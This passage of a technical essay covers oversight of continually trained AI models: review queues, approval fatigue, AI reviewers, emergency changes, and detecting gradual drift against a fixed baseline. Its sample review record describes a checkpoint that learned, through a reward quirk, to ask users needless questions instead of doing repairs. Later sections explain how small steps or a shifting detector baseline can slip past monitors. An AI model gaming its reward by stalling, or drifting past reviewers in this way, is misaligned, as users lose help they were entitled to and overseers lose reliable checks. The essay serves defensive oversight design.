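| What changed | On 6,000 replayed requests, the new checkpoint edited files in 56% of sessions, against 60% for the approved baseline. In the other 240 sessions it asked a question instead. The difference is significant at the 0.1% level. |
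| Example cases | A user reported that an invoice page showed dates a day early in New York. The baseline corrected the time zone conversion. The new checkpoint asked which time zone to use, although the project's settings file gives it. Another user wanted "the report" to load faster, in a project with three reports. The baseline worked on the wrong one, and the new checkpoint asked which one the user meant. |
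| Likely reason for the reward | A failed edit scores −1 and a question scores 0. All 240 missing edits were in the hardest fifth of repair requests, where the edit rate fell from 50% to 25%. |
| Test results | The reviewer read 100 of the 240 pairs, chosen at random. The question was necessary in 18. In 82, the request or the project already contained the answer. The checkpoint passed every security test. Replay could not show how users would have replied. |
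| Who is affected | About 4,000 of 100,000 sessions a day, all of them difficult repairs. |
| How to undo it | Keep serving the baseline and resume training from it. No user has received the new checkpoint. |
| Decision | Refused. The training team will penalise questions that the project already answers. The 18 necessary questions become test cases, so that the next checkpoint does not stop asking altogether. |
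| Expiry | The decision lapses after 14 days, or as soon as the reward changes. |

The sample of 100 is small, but it is enough to estimate that roughly 12 to 27% of the questions were necessary. Reading the remaining 140 pairs would therefore hardly have changed the decision. If most of the questions had been necessary, the same fall in edits would have been an improvement. The refusal expires because someone might otherwise cite it after the facts had changed, as ExxonMobil's managers did with their old permission at Torrance.

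### How long changes wait

Reading 100 pairs at two minutes each takes more than three hours, so a small team might complete only three such reviews a day. Suppose that 2.4 of the hypothetical assistant's 4.8 daily checkpoints need one. The team appears to have time to spare. In the simplest queueing model, known as M/M/1, the mean time from flag to decision is

*W* = 1 ÷ (*μ* − *λ*)

where *μ* is the number of reviews the team can complete in a day and *λ* is the number of flagged changes that arrive.

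| Flagged changes a day | Mean time to a decision | New checkpoints in that time | Changes waiting or under review, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 1.67 days | 8 | 4 |
| 2.7 | 3.3 days | 16 | 9 |
| 2.9 | 10 days | 48 | 29 |
| 3 or more | Grows without limit | – | – |

Increasing the workload by about a fifth makes the delay six times as long. Reviewers cannot save unused time from a quiet morning for later, so they must clear the backlog from each busy spell with their spare capacity. When 2.9 changes arrive a day, that spare capacity is a tenth of a review a day.

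The model assumes that flags arrive independently and at random, that review times vary widely, and that the team reviews one change at a time in order of arrival. It also assumes that every change in the queue gets a decision and that the rates stay constant long enough for the queue to settle. If every review took exactly eight hours, the mean times for 2.4 and 2.9 flags a day would fall to about one day and five days. If flags arrived in bursts, the mean times would rise. Taking weekends off would be worse still, because a team that completed three reviews each working day would finish 15 a week, while 2.4 flags a day would add 16.8, so the backlog would keep growing. Even without weekends off, long delays at 2.9 flags a day would not be obvious at first, because an empty queue would take many months to reach its average length.

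Training continues during review, so the operator has to choose which checkpoint to train further. If it builds each new checkpoint on the last one, approved or not, every later checkpoint inherits the changes still under review. If reviewers refuse one flagged change in ten, a checkpoint with four pending changes has about a one in three chance of containing at least one that they will refuse. With 29 pending, the chance is 95%. After a refusal, the operator must discard everything built on the refused change or try to train the behaviour out.

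The operator can instead start each new checkpoint from the approved baseline. Refusing a checkpoint then discards only that checkpoint, but new checkpoints cannot build on what earlier ones learned until those are approved. Either way, users still have the old version during review, so their sessions match the model in training less closely.

Human programmers run into a similar problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a study at a large software company, describes a developer whose team had several interdependent changes open at once, which made it impossible to know what merging any of them would do.

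### What overloaded reviewers do

The queueing formula treats review quality as fixed, but people under pressure tend to work faster by looking less closely. Irving Oil's refinery produced about 500 changes a quarter, or five to six a day, and most of them needed the same few experts. Tew and colleagues report that the overload caused both a backlog and "rubber stamping". Final approvers sometimes passed changes that had no action plan or carried a risk that reviewers had marked as intolerable. Some staff avoided sending changes to colleagues who might object. The paper does not report how often these failures happened.

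Control rooms provide firmer numbers. Before the fatal 2022 fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, operators received 3,712 alarms in nearly 12 hours, an average of about 52 every ten minutes, with a peak of 281. People can respond to at most ten in that time, according to AIHA (2024), an association for workplace health specialists. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the number of alarms contributed to delays and errors. A reviewer of checkpoints has hours rather than seconds for each decision, so the comparison applies better to users who approve an agent's actions one by one.

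Those users develop what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but that figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue because most requests are probably harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

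Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the damage. But that would have been equally true at the start of a session, so it doesn't easily explain the decline. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which supported its decision to replace most of these requests with an automatic check.

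Programmers who review AI-written code have more time for each decision, yet they too seem to become less careful. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on the code fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest, and the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. The agents may have improved over the seven months studied, which would justify some of the extra approvals. But the reviewers who became more lenient also tended to comment less, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell.

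In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier volume, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
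| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps the lost human reviews had caught little, or the AI reviews replaced them well enough. He and colleagues warn that reversals are a crude measure that misses many defects, so the result rules out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline.

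Data from public projects are more mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that humans reviewed between 62% and 75% of merged AI-written pull requests each month from January to May 2026, with no steady trend. The two studies weight projects differently. Overload is therefore not inevitable, although a count of reviews doesn't measure their depth. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47% of developers said that reviews less thorough than they wanted had become more common since AI-assisted coding began, while 19% said they had become less common.

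### Ways to shorten the queue

The most direct remedy is more reviewers. At 2.9 flagged changes a day, a team that could complete 3.5 reviews a day instead of 3 would cut the mean time from flag to completed review from ten days to 1.67. The operator would be paying reviewers who are idle for part of the week, and a manager who sees only the idle hours will be tempted to cut staff.

Sorting changes by consequence has smaller drawbacks. Suppose 0.5 of the 2.9 daily changes could cause serious harm, and reviewers always take those first when they finish a review. In the same queueing model, the mean time for a serious change falls to about 17 hours, while the mean for the others rises from ten days to about 12. Software projects already seem to sort changes this way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that projects that sometimes merge without review skipped it for 69% of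 agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes. Reviewing tests less often than bug fixes would be unwise for a learning system, because a weakened test lets later faults through.

An operator can batch related flags into one review. A checkpoint built on a flagged one will usually raise the same flag again, and the operator can add the repeat to the existing file. If one flag in five were a repeat, arrivals would fall from 2.9 a day to 2.3, and the mean time would fall to about a day and a half. Batching unrelated changes is riskier, because a reviewer who finds one fault must refuse the whole batch or spend time separating the changes. But people may think harder about one larger question than about many small ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents and only 3% of individual requests, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

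A slower release cycle produces fewer checkpoints but puts more learning into each, so the number of flags will not fall in proportion. A milder way to slow releases is to cap pending changes at, say, four, and pause training when the queue is full. The pause also shows the people who want the next release that there are too few reviewers.

The operator can also review only a random sample of the less serious changes. Reviewing one in five would cut that part of the work by 80% and show how often such changes are bad. But four out of five bad changes would take effect without review, so sampling suits only changes that would do little harm if they were bad.

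Limiting what the system can do leaves less to review. One way to do this is with a sandbox, an isolated area in which an agent can act without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that a sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. The protection depends on someone having configured the sandbox correctly.

None of these measures keeps a tired reviewer careful. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of consecutive approvals. An operator could also copy Anthropic's experiment by occasionally putting a checkpoint with a known fault in its own queue. If reviewers approve it, the operator learns, without harming any user, that its reviews are too fast to be reliable.

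### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer costs little and doesn't tire. In Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches that had all passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. Stricter tests and a further check of each patch showed that 55 were wrong. A review by the largest model cost about nine cents, but the reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong patches at the best setting and 78% at the worst. In 315 reviews of correct patches across all settings, the models rejected 27, about 9%. Some of the acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the wrong patches the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked.

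Other measurements are more favourable. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent that could run programs accepted none of 157 faulty ones, but it also rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. Those programs were short exercises. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested agents on real pull requests. The best agent found 71.9% of known bugs in its first five comments, compared with 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier. Agents did up to 25.5% worse on private company code, where the faults depended more on knowledge of the project, and they missed more faults in large changes.

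No comparable figures exist for reviews of a whole checkpoint, so an operator would have to test its own AI reviewer on checkpoints with known faults.

A second AI reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two reviewers that each miss 45% of bad changes will together miss about 20% if their errors are independent, but still 45% if they have the same blind spots. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one set of tests, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors were more closely correlated among larger and more accurate models. Using a different supplier does not fully solve this, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes judges from different companies going wrong in the same places.

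AI reviewers may also prefer AI work. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but an AI judge rated them 310 for overall usefulness and rated GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490, on a scale like chess ratings. A reviewer with that bias might approve a checkpoint because it had become more fluent. The danger is greatest when the reviewer is a copy of the learning system, because training may have changed both in the same way.

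Without an AI reviewer, flagged changes may go to a person who has stopped reading them. In Anthropic's experiment, its automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, more than six times as many as the testers did. AI review therefore suits frequent, narrow decisions, leaving the few serious ones to people.

Suppose the hypothetical operator sends the less serious flags, 2.4 a day, to an AI reviewer, which passes a third of them on to people. The human team would then receive 1.3 changes a day, and its mean turnaround time would fall to about 14 hours. If one in ten of the less serious changes were bad and the AI reviewer accepted 45% of those, about three bad changes a month would take effect. An operator may accept that rate for changes to the length of replies.

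AI assistance for human reviewers has so far been disappointing. Of the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey who answered questions about its effects, 68% thought AI made their reviews faster. Yet those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, though heavy workloads may have led people to adopt it. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to more minor faults, but did not help them find more of the serious ones or finish sooner. This is a mild form of automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's suggestions replace one's own search.

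### When time runs out

An operator needs a rule for changes that nobody has reviewed by their deadline. Letting them lapse is the safer default for new behaviour, because the old version stays in service. If they take effect automatically instead, a long enough backlog means that changes go live without review. Many tools have no deadline. Four of the five systems tested for *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* wait indefinitely for an answer.

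The log should record a lapsed change as unreviewed, not refused. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a similar fault, in which a program that was shutting down answered an open request with "cancel" and the agent took this as a person's refusal. A learning system trained on lapses recorded as refusals would learn to avoid behaviour that no one had objected to.

When a reviewer refuses a change, the system may find another way to the same end. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach. If a refused habit returns in a new form, it should go to the reviewer who refused the original, with the earlier file attached.

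### The cost of waiting

Refusing changes by default protects users only if the current version is acceptable. Zhou and colleagues describe the general trade-off: early adoption relies on limited evidence, while waiting allows broader tests but delays the benefit. When the change is a safety fix, delaying it causes harm.

Suppose the hypothetical assistant's live version deletes files outside the user's project ten times a day, and a new checkpoint seems to fix this. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the checkpoint has a hidden fault that would damage 200 projects before the operator withdrew it. Waiting 1.67 days allows about 17 more deletions, and waiting ten days allows 100. Releasing the checkpoint unreviewed damages an expected ten projects (5% of 200). On these figures, releasing it immediately does less harm than either wait.

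But the operator can also withdraw the assistant's permission to delete anything outside the project, which stops the deletions within minutes and leaves time to review the fix. Users lose a convenience for a few days. OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's system prompt was a similar stopgap.

Every emergency route attracts people who are merely in a hurry. At Irving Oil, staff had to bring an emergency change up to the normal requirements or reverse it within 24 hours. Some labelled ordinary changes as emergencies to get quick approval, and colleagues found it difficult to stop a change once work had begun. An operator can make the label less attractive with five rules:

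1. Somebody must identify harm that is happening now or is about to happen. A missed release date does not qualify.
2. The operator first tries to restore an approved version, withdraw a permission or switch off a feature. An unreviewed version may go live only if none of these would stop the harm.
3. Two people authorise the change. One must be able to judge it technically, which nobody at the Equilon meeting could do, and the other must have no responsibility for the release date.
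4. The change lapses after 24 hours unless a full review has approved it. The software then restores the approved baseline with the affected feature switched off, so that the original harm does not return.
5. No later checkpoint may build on the change until it has passed that review.

The last two rules remove most of the reward for passing off an ordinary improvement as an emergency, because the improvement would disappear the next day and hold up further training. They also require a reviewer who can drop other work at once. At three reviews a day, each takes eight hours on average, so a change that first waited its turn could easily miss the limit.

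Irving Oil also counts its emergency changes. Tew and colleagues say no particular number is right, but the coordinator should investigate if the number is rising. The hypothetical operator might allow three a month. If a fourth is needed, the operator should never block it, but should suspend ordinary releases until someone outside the team has examined the first three.

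## Catching gradual drift that passes every review

Reviewers normally see only the changes that raise a flag, so a large change can get past them if it arrives in small enough steps. Suppose the hypothetical coding assistant gets a new checkpoint every five hours, and the rate at which it edits files falls by 0.3 percentage points each time. The operator flags any difference of at least 2 points. If the operator compares each checkpoint only with the previous one, it flags nothing. After a week and about 34 checkpoints, the edit rate has fallen from 60% to about 50%.

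Comparing each checkpoint with the approved baseline reveals the fall much sooner. The sixth checkpoint is 1.8 points below the baseline and the seventh is 2.1, so the fall passes the threshold after about 35 hours.

Chance variation makes the timing of the flag less certain. The assistant handles about 20,800 sessions in five hours, and the difference between two samples of that size has a standard error of about half a point. The seventh checkpoint therefore has a 58% chance of raising the flag, and the eighth has an 80% chance. Comparisons with the previous checkpoint would raise a flag by chance about once every two or three years.

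Monitoring revealed that Composer's edit rate was falling, although Jackson and colleagues also check before each release whether the new version is worse than the previous one.

### How small steps add up

The total variation distance between two versions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the probabilities of behaviour *x* under the two versions, it is

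TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ × Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

For a yes-or-no behaviour, such as whether the assistant edits a file, this is just the difference between the two rates. The distance from the first version to the last can never exceed the sum of the steps between them:

TV(*P*₀, *P*ₙ) ≤ TV(*P*₀, *P*₁) + TV(*P*₁, *P*₂) + … + TV(*P*ₙ₋₁, *P*ₙ)

Thirty-four steps of 0.01 can add up to a total change of 0.34. Something the assistant used to do in 1% of sessions could then happen in 35% of them. The total gets that high only if every step changes the behavior in the same direction.

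Measuring the total change directly is far easier than trying to control it with a stricter limit on each step. To guarantee a change of no more than 5 points in a week, an operator would have to hold each of the 34 steps to about 0.15 points. Detecting a change that small in the edit rate takes about 1.7 million sessions from each version, roughly 80 times what the assistant handles in five hours.

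The operator should apply this distance to a short list of behaviours, such as the methods the assistant uses to repair a build. Two checkpoints rarely write the same long reply word for word, so the distance between their complete outputs may be close to its maximum of 1 even when they behave alike.

Training programs often limit each update with another measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

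KL(*P*, *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) × ln[*P*(*x*) ÷ *Q*(*x*)]

An operator cannot limit total drift by adding up the KL divergences between successive checkpoints, because the divergence between the baseline and the last checkpoint can be much larger than their sum. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the difference. Thirty-four equal steps in one direction therefore produce about 34² times the divergence of one step, while their sum is only 34 times as large. In the hypothetical assistant's week, the steps add up to about 0.0006, but the divergence between the baseline and the last checkpoint is about 0.021. An operator who added up the steps against a KL budget of 0.005 would think the assistant had used about an eighth of the budget, when its actual divergence was about four times the budget.

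The operator can avoid this problem with a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, under which the total variation distance is at most √(KL ÷ 2). The operator converts each step's KL to a distance and adds the results. For the assistant's week, this gives an upper limit of 0.103, just above the true change of 0.102.

### Rules that passed one at a time

Behaviour can also get worse even when every step has passed a test. When Tayebati and colleagues tried out their system for rule-writing agents, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna did worse on the app tasks as its rules accumulated, although each rule had passed the gate. The researchers compared its score on each task with that of an agent without the system, so a run of harder tasks could not explain the decline.

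| Part of the run | Average advantage over the agent without the system |
|---|---|
| First quarter | +0.017 |
| Second quarter | +0.009 |
| Third quarter | +0.006 |
| Fourth quarter | −0.016 |

Between the first quarter and the last, the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The text the model read on each turn grew from 1.5 to 2.5 times what the agent without the system read.

Tayebati and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The growing collection may have competed for the model's attention, or rules that were sound individually may have conflicted. Their data cannot distinguish between these causes. Testing every pair of rules for conflicts would soon become impractical, since 13 rules form 78 pairs and 70 rules form 2,415.

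The system did have a check on the whole collection. It replayed the saved cases with all the current rules in force, and failed the collection if any case dropped by 0.05 or more on any measure. The researchers give three reasons why this check could not have registered the decline:

- It replayed only cases saved after earlier failures, whereas the decline appeared across all the tasks.
- It looked for a drop of at least 0.05 in a single case, whereas the loss was smaller and spread over many tasks.
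- If the cause was the difficulty of finding the right rule among 70, replaying an old case might not recreate the search that the live agent had to make.

This result comes from one of five configurations with records detailed enough to show a trend. Even if none of the five had a real trend, there would be about a one in ten chance that at least one would appear this strong. An agent using GPT-5.6 Terra kept its advantage on the same kind of task while its rules grew from 10 to 47. The study gives a reason to test accumulated rules together, but it does not establish how many rules are too many.

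### Creeping change in industry

Goff, Wilday and Holroyd, who worked at the laboratory of the British safety regulator HSE, define creeping change in *Creeping Changes* (2015) as small changes that can add up to a significant one, but whose risk nobody has assessed because each was so gradual. Between 2011 and 2013, HSE inspected how offshore oil and gas operators managed ageing equipment, according to its *Ageing and life extension of offshore installations*. The inspectors found too few systems for dealing with creeping change. They also found that operators could make better use of trends in their data, according to HSE's *Benefits of data management and data trending*.

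Goff and colleagues describe a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, that exploded over Afghanistan in 2006 after escaped fuel caught fire, killing 14 people. Fuel leaks on Nimrods had increased fourfold since 1983, to about 40 a year, a rise of only about 6% a year. Nobody had analysed the trend. Staff treated leaks as separate incidents and as inevitable in a large, old aircraft. Similarly, at BP's Texas City refinery, workers' trailers had stood in the same dangerous area during maintenance for 30 years without anyone questioning it.

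Goff and colleagues warn that changes that have been through management of change can still interact with one another, or with gradual changes that nobody reviewed. HSE's laboratory therefore developed a separate study of accumulated change, which the Energy Institute, an industry body, published as *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017). In the study, a group that includes managers, engineers and maintenance workers goes through a list of keywords, discusses what has changed under each, and picks out neglected areas for closer study.

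*Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology* (Goff and Holroyd, 2017) reports trials at three sites run by the energy company Centrica. One group covered an entire offshore gas storage installation in a day. The method worked best on a whole site or a large section of plant, where many changes could have combined. The group at a gas terminal found fewer problems because the site had recently updated its main hazard study, but it still found some caused by changes made to solve earlier problems.

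The energy company E.ON later adapted the method for its power plants and plans to repeat the study every five years. Holroyd, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *Creeping Change Hazard Identification (CCHAZID) for Managing Major Accident Hazards*, explain that gradual changes may never individually reach the threshold for a formal review. But if a change has already been through management of change, E.ON's group does not discuss it further, because it assumes that the earlier review dealt with the risks. This saves time but leaves out interactions between approved changes. An AI operator who copied this shortcut would have skipped all 70 rules in Tayebati and colleagues' study, because each had its own test.

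### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

American medical device regulation allows a much longer chain of comparisons. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can bring a device to market by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, known as its predicate. The predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an older device, and so on.

Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced one of these chains. The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip socket in July 2008 without a clinical study. Its ancestry went back more than five decades and included 95 devices. In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the implant had needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that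 year.

Long chains are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015 and found a median of 33 ancestors per mesh and a maximum of 165. A device's purpose can shift along the chain, which critics call predicate creep. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a test that identifies where a tumour originated. The test's predicate was software that helped diagnose autoimmune disorders, and that software's predicate was a screening kit for illegal drugs. All three used a program to compare a sample with a database.

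Comparison with a predecessor can also preserve an old fault. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* points out that equivalence supports only the conclusion that a device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate. The predicate may itself be unsafe. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) explains that a device can still serve as a predicate after its maker has voluntarily recalled it.

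The hip case does not prove that accumulated small changes caused the failures. Ardaugh and colleagues chose an implant already known to fail, and a single design feature may have been at fault. But having 95 ancestors was no substitute for testing the implant itself. Comparing it with the oldest ancestor would have helped little if nobody had tested that one either. A fixed baseline is useful to an AI operator only if that version passed a full review, and being the first version released is not enough.

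### Baselines that move with the system

An operator may let its monitoring software update the baseline automatically, so that it stops flagging behaviour everyone has come to accept. People sometimes lower safety standards in the same way. Goff and colleagues describe offshore cranes that needed repairs to keep their rating for lifting people. Some operators lowered the rating instead, which caused problems later when they needed to move workers onto a ship.

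The choice of baseline determines whether the hypothetical assistant's falling edit rate ever raises a flag. The table ignores chance variation.

| What the operator compares each checkpoint with | Gap at the 34th checkpoint | First flag |
|---|---|---|
| The previous checkpoint | 0.3 points | Never |
| The average of the previous 12 checkpoints | 1.95 points | Never |
| The average of all versions since approval | 5.25 points | 13th checkpoint, after 65 hours |
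| The approved baseline | 10.2 points | 7th checkpoint, after 35 hours |

If the baseline for normal behaviour is an average of the last 12 checkpoints, which cover two and a half days, it falls as fast as the edit rate does, so the gap between them stays just under 2 points for as long as the decline continues.

*Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses how far an attacker could exploit this weakness in a detector that learns from the network traffic it accepts. The detector averages stored examples of normal traffic and accepts new traffic within a fixed distance *r* of that average. An attacker can send traffic just inside the limit, wait for the average to move, and then send traffic slightly further out.

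The result depends on how much the detector remembers. Suppose it starts with *n* examples and the attacker supplies all of the next *k*. With a limited memory, each new example replaces an old one, and the average can move by

*r* × *k* ÷ *n*

which grows without limit at a steady pace. With an unlimited memory, each new example has less influence than the last, and the average can move by at most about

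*r* × ln(1 + *k* ÷ *n*)

If the detector starts with 1,000 examples, the attacker needs about 5,000 new ones to move the average by 5*r* in the first case and 147,000 in the second. Unlimited memory therefore slows the attack greatly without stopping it. It also makes the detector slow to accept a legitimate change.

Kloft and Laskov assumed an attacker who knows exactly how the detector works, so their figures describe the worst case. But a learning system can shift its own baseline without an attacker. If a fault in the reward always favours fewer edits, each checkpoint makes fewer edits than the last, and each one that passes review lowers the baseline average.

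They also found that the attacker's progress levels off if the other examples keep coming from the original traffic. An attacker who supplies half of the new examples can, on average, move a limited-memory detector by no more than *r*. An operator can apply this by reserving part of the detector's memory for recordings of the approved baseline.

Training data can provide a similar anchor. Sengupta cites a result by Fu and colleagues on models trained partly on their own output. If a share α of each round's data is real, their limit on the total shift after *t* rounds is proportional to

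[1 − (1 − α)ᵗ] ÷ α

With 10% real data, this factor is 9.7 after 34 rounds and never exceeds 10. As the share of real data approaches zero, the factor after 34 rounds approaches 34, and it keeps growing with more rounds. The formula gives only an upper bound on how far the model can shift, so the actual shift may be smaller.

### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy would reliably deal with both the falling edit rate and the decline under 70 rules.

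| Remedy | Falling edit rate | Decline under 70 rules | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Flags it at about the seventh checkpoint | Flags it only if the operator also runs ordinary tasks without the rules | Keeping an old version in working order |
| Budget for total change | Stops releases once the fall uses up the budget | Works only if the budget covers task scores | More reviews when the system learns quickly |
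| Periodic full review | Finds it at the next review | May find it, if reviewers consider the rules together | Staff time |
| Retirement of old rules | Has no effect, because the change is in the weights | May prevent it | The risk of removing a rule that still matters |
| Tests of the accumulated state | Find it if they measure editing | Find it with enough ordinary tasks | Computing time |

Operators should try a fixed baseline first because it needs little beyond the measurements they already make. They should still compare each checkpoint with its predecessor, since that shows when a sudden change began. Making both comparisons could double the number of false flags, from about two every three days to four. A CUSUM chart can detect a slow decline with fewer sessions if its baseline rate also stays fixed.

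A budget for total change limits how far the system may move before it needs another full review, even if reviewers have cleared every flag. It can also account for changes spread over several behaviours. Suppose two ways of repairing a build each become 1.9 percentage points less common and two others each become 1.9 points more common. None of the four changes reaches the 2-point threshold, but together they produce a total variation distance of 0.038, which is most of a budget of 0.05.

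The operator should measure this distance directly from the baseline rather than add up the measured steps. Two samples of 20,800 sessions from an unchanged assistant would differ in edit rate by about 0.4 points on average through chance. Over a week's 34 checkpoints, those differences would add up to 13 points of apparent change.

A unit of change is harder to choose for a harness than for a rate. Sengupta measures how far a small set of adjustable settings has moved and adds one unit if the harness differs at all, so a minor rewording counts as much as a new rule about when to stop. Sengupta's error budget does not limit how far the system can drift from its starting point over a long series of correct approvals.

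Periodic full reviews can find changes that no measure covers. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on the Management of Ageing and Life Extension* (2012) describes a legal requirement for offshore operators to review an installation's whole safety case, the documented argument that it is safe, every five years. Operators must check for ageing and changes in operating conditions. E.ON also plans an annual questionnaire to show whether a site needs its next study early. An AI operator should set the interval between full reviews by the number of changes as well as by the calendar, because the hypothetical assistant would release about 8,800 checkpoints in five years.

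Several of E.ON's prompts would suit a learning system with little change, such as whether changes have concentrated in one part of the system, what proportion of alarms staff ignore, and whether people have started working around procedures. The answers depend on who takes part in the review. At Centrica's offshore site, only one offshore worker could attend, and only for the afternoon, but he contributed a great deal that the others could not have known. For a coding assistant, the equivalent would be support staff who handle complaints. Goff and Holroyd also recommend a chair with no direct involvement in the site, since people who work there may have stopped noticing its problems.

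Retiring old rules keeps the collection small enough to understand. Tayebati and colleagues' system records the case and the improvement that justified each rule, so the operator can later rerun that case without the rule and retire the rule if the agent now succeeds. The operator should repeat the test several times because an agent's results vary between runs. How often an agent uses a rule is a less reliable guide, because a rule against deleting backups may be needed only once a year. Removing a rule is also a change, so it should pass the same gate as adding one.

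To test the accumulated state, the operator should give the agent a random sample of ordinary tasks, once with all its current rules and once with only those in the approved baseline. The agent should have to search the full collection for the rules it needs, as it does in live use. Judging by the spread of scores in Tayebati and colleagues' study, detecting an average loss of 0.016 would take a few hundred tasks. The operator could also keep a random 1% of users on the approved baseline. That comparison includes how people adapt to the new version, but the users kept on the baseline miss any improvements in the meantime.

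### When useful learning uses up the budget

Useful learning also moves a system away from its baseline. If the hypothetical assistant had good reason to edit less often, a fall of 0.3 points per checkpoint would still use up a 5-point budget at the 17th checkpoint, after about three and a half days. An operator that treated the budget as a hard limit would then have to stop improving its product.

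Running out of budget should instead lead to a full review. If the reviewers approve the current version, it becomes the new baseline with a fresh budget. The operator can also avoid counting plain improvements against the budget. For example, a checkpoint that fixes more bugs by the usual steps has not changed its methods, so it would use none of a budget for changes in methods. A budget for changes in how often the assistant refuses malicious requests might count only decreases, as long as another measure shows whether the assistant has begun to refuse harmless requests. If reviews are still too frequent, the operator has to choose between a larger budget and slower learning.

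A baseline can also become outdated as conditions change. Oil & Gas UK contrasts two bridges over the Firth of Forth in Scotland. The rail bridge, which opened in 1890, was still in service in 2012 after continual inspection and replacement of parts. The road bridge, which opened in 1964, was already deteriorating by then and carried far more traffic than its designers had allowed for. A coding assistant approved a year ago may similarly face programming languages and attacks that its reviewers never considered, so behaving exactly as it did then would not prove that it is safe.

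The operator therefore needs to refresh the test requests and run both the baseline and the current version on them. If both do badly, the world has probably changed and the baseline needs replacing. If only the current version does badly, what it has learned is the more likely cause.

Replacing the baseline too readily would let gradual drift pass review again. Suppose the assistant's edit rate falls by 2.1 points every seven checkpoints, and reviewers approve a new baseline each time. By the fourth approval, at the 28th checkpoint, the rate would have fallen by 8.4 points, although no reviewer had considered a fall of more than 2.1. The review file should therefore show the change since both the first approved baseline and the latest one.

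Some limits should stay fixed even when the baseline moves. For example, the operator might require every version to refuse at least 99% of malicious test requests, regardless of its predecessor's refusal rate. Lowering that figure would change the tests, so it would need an independent review.
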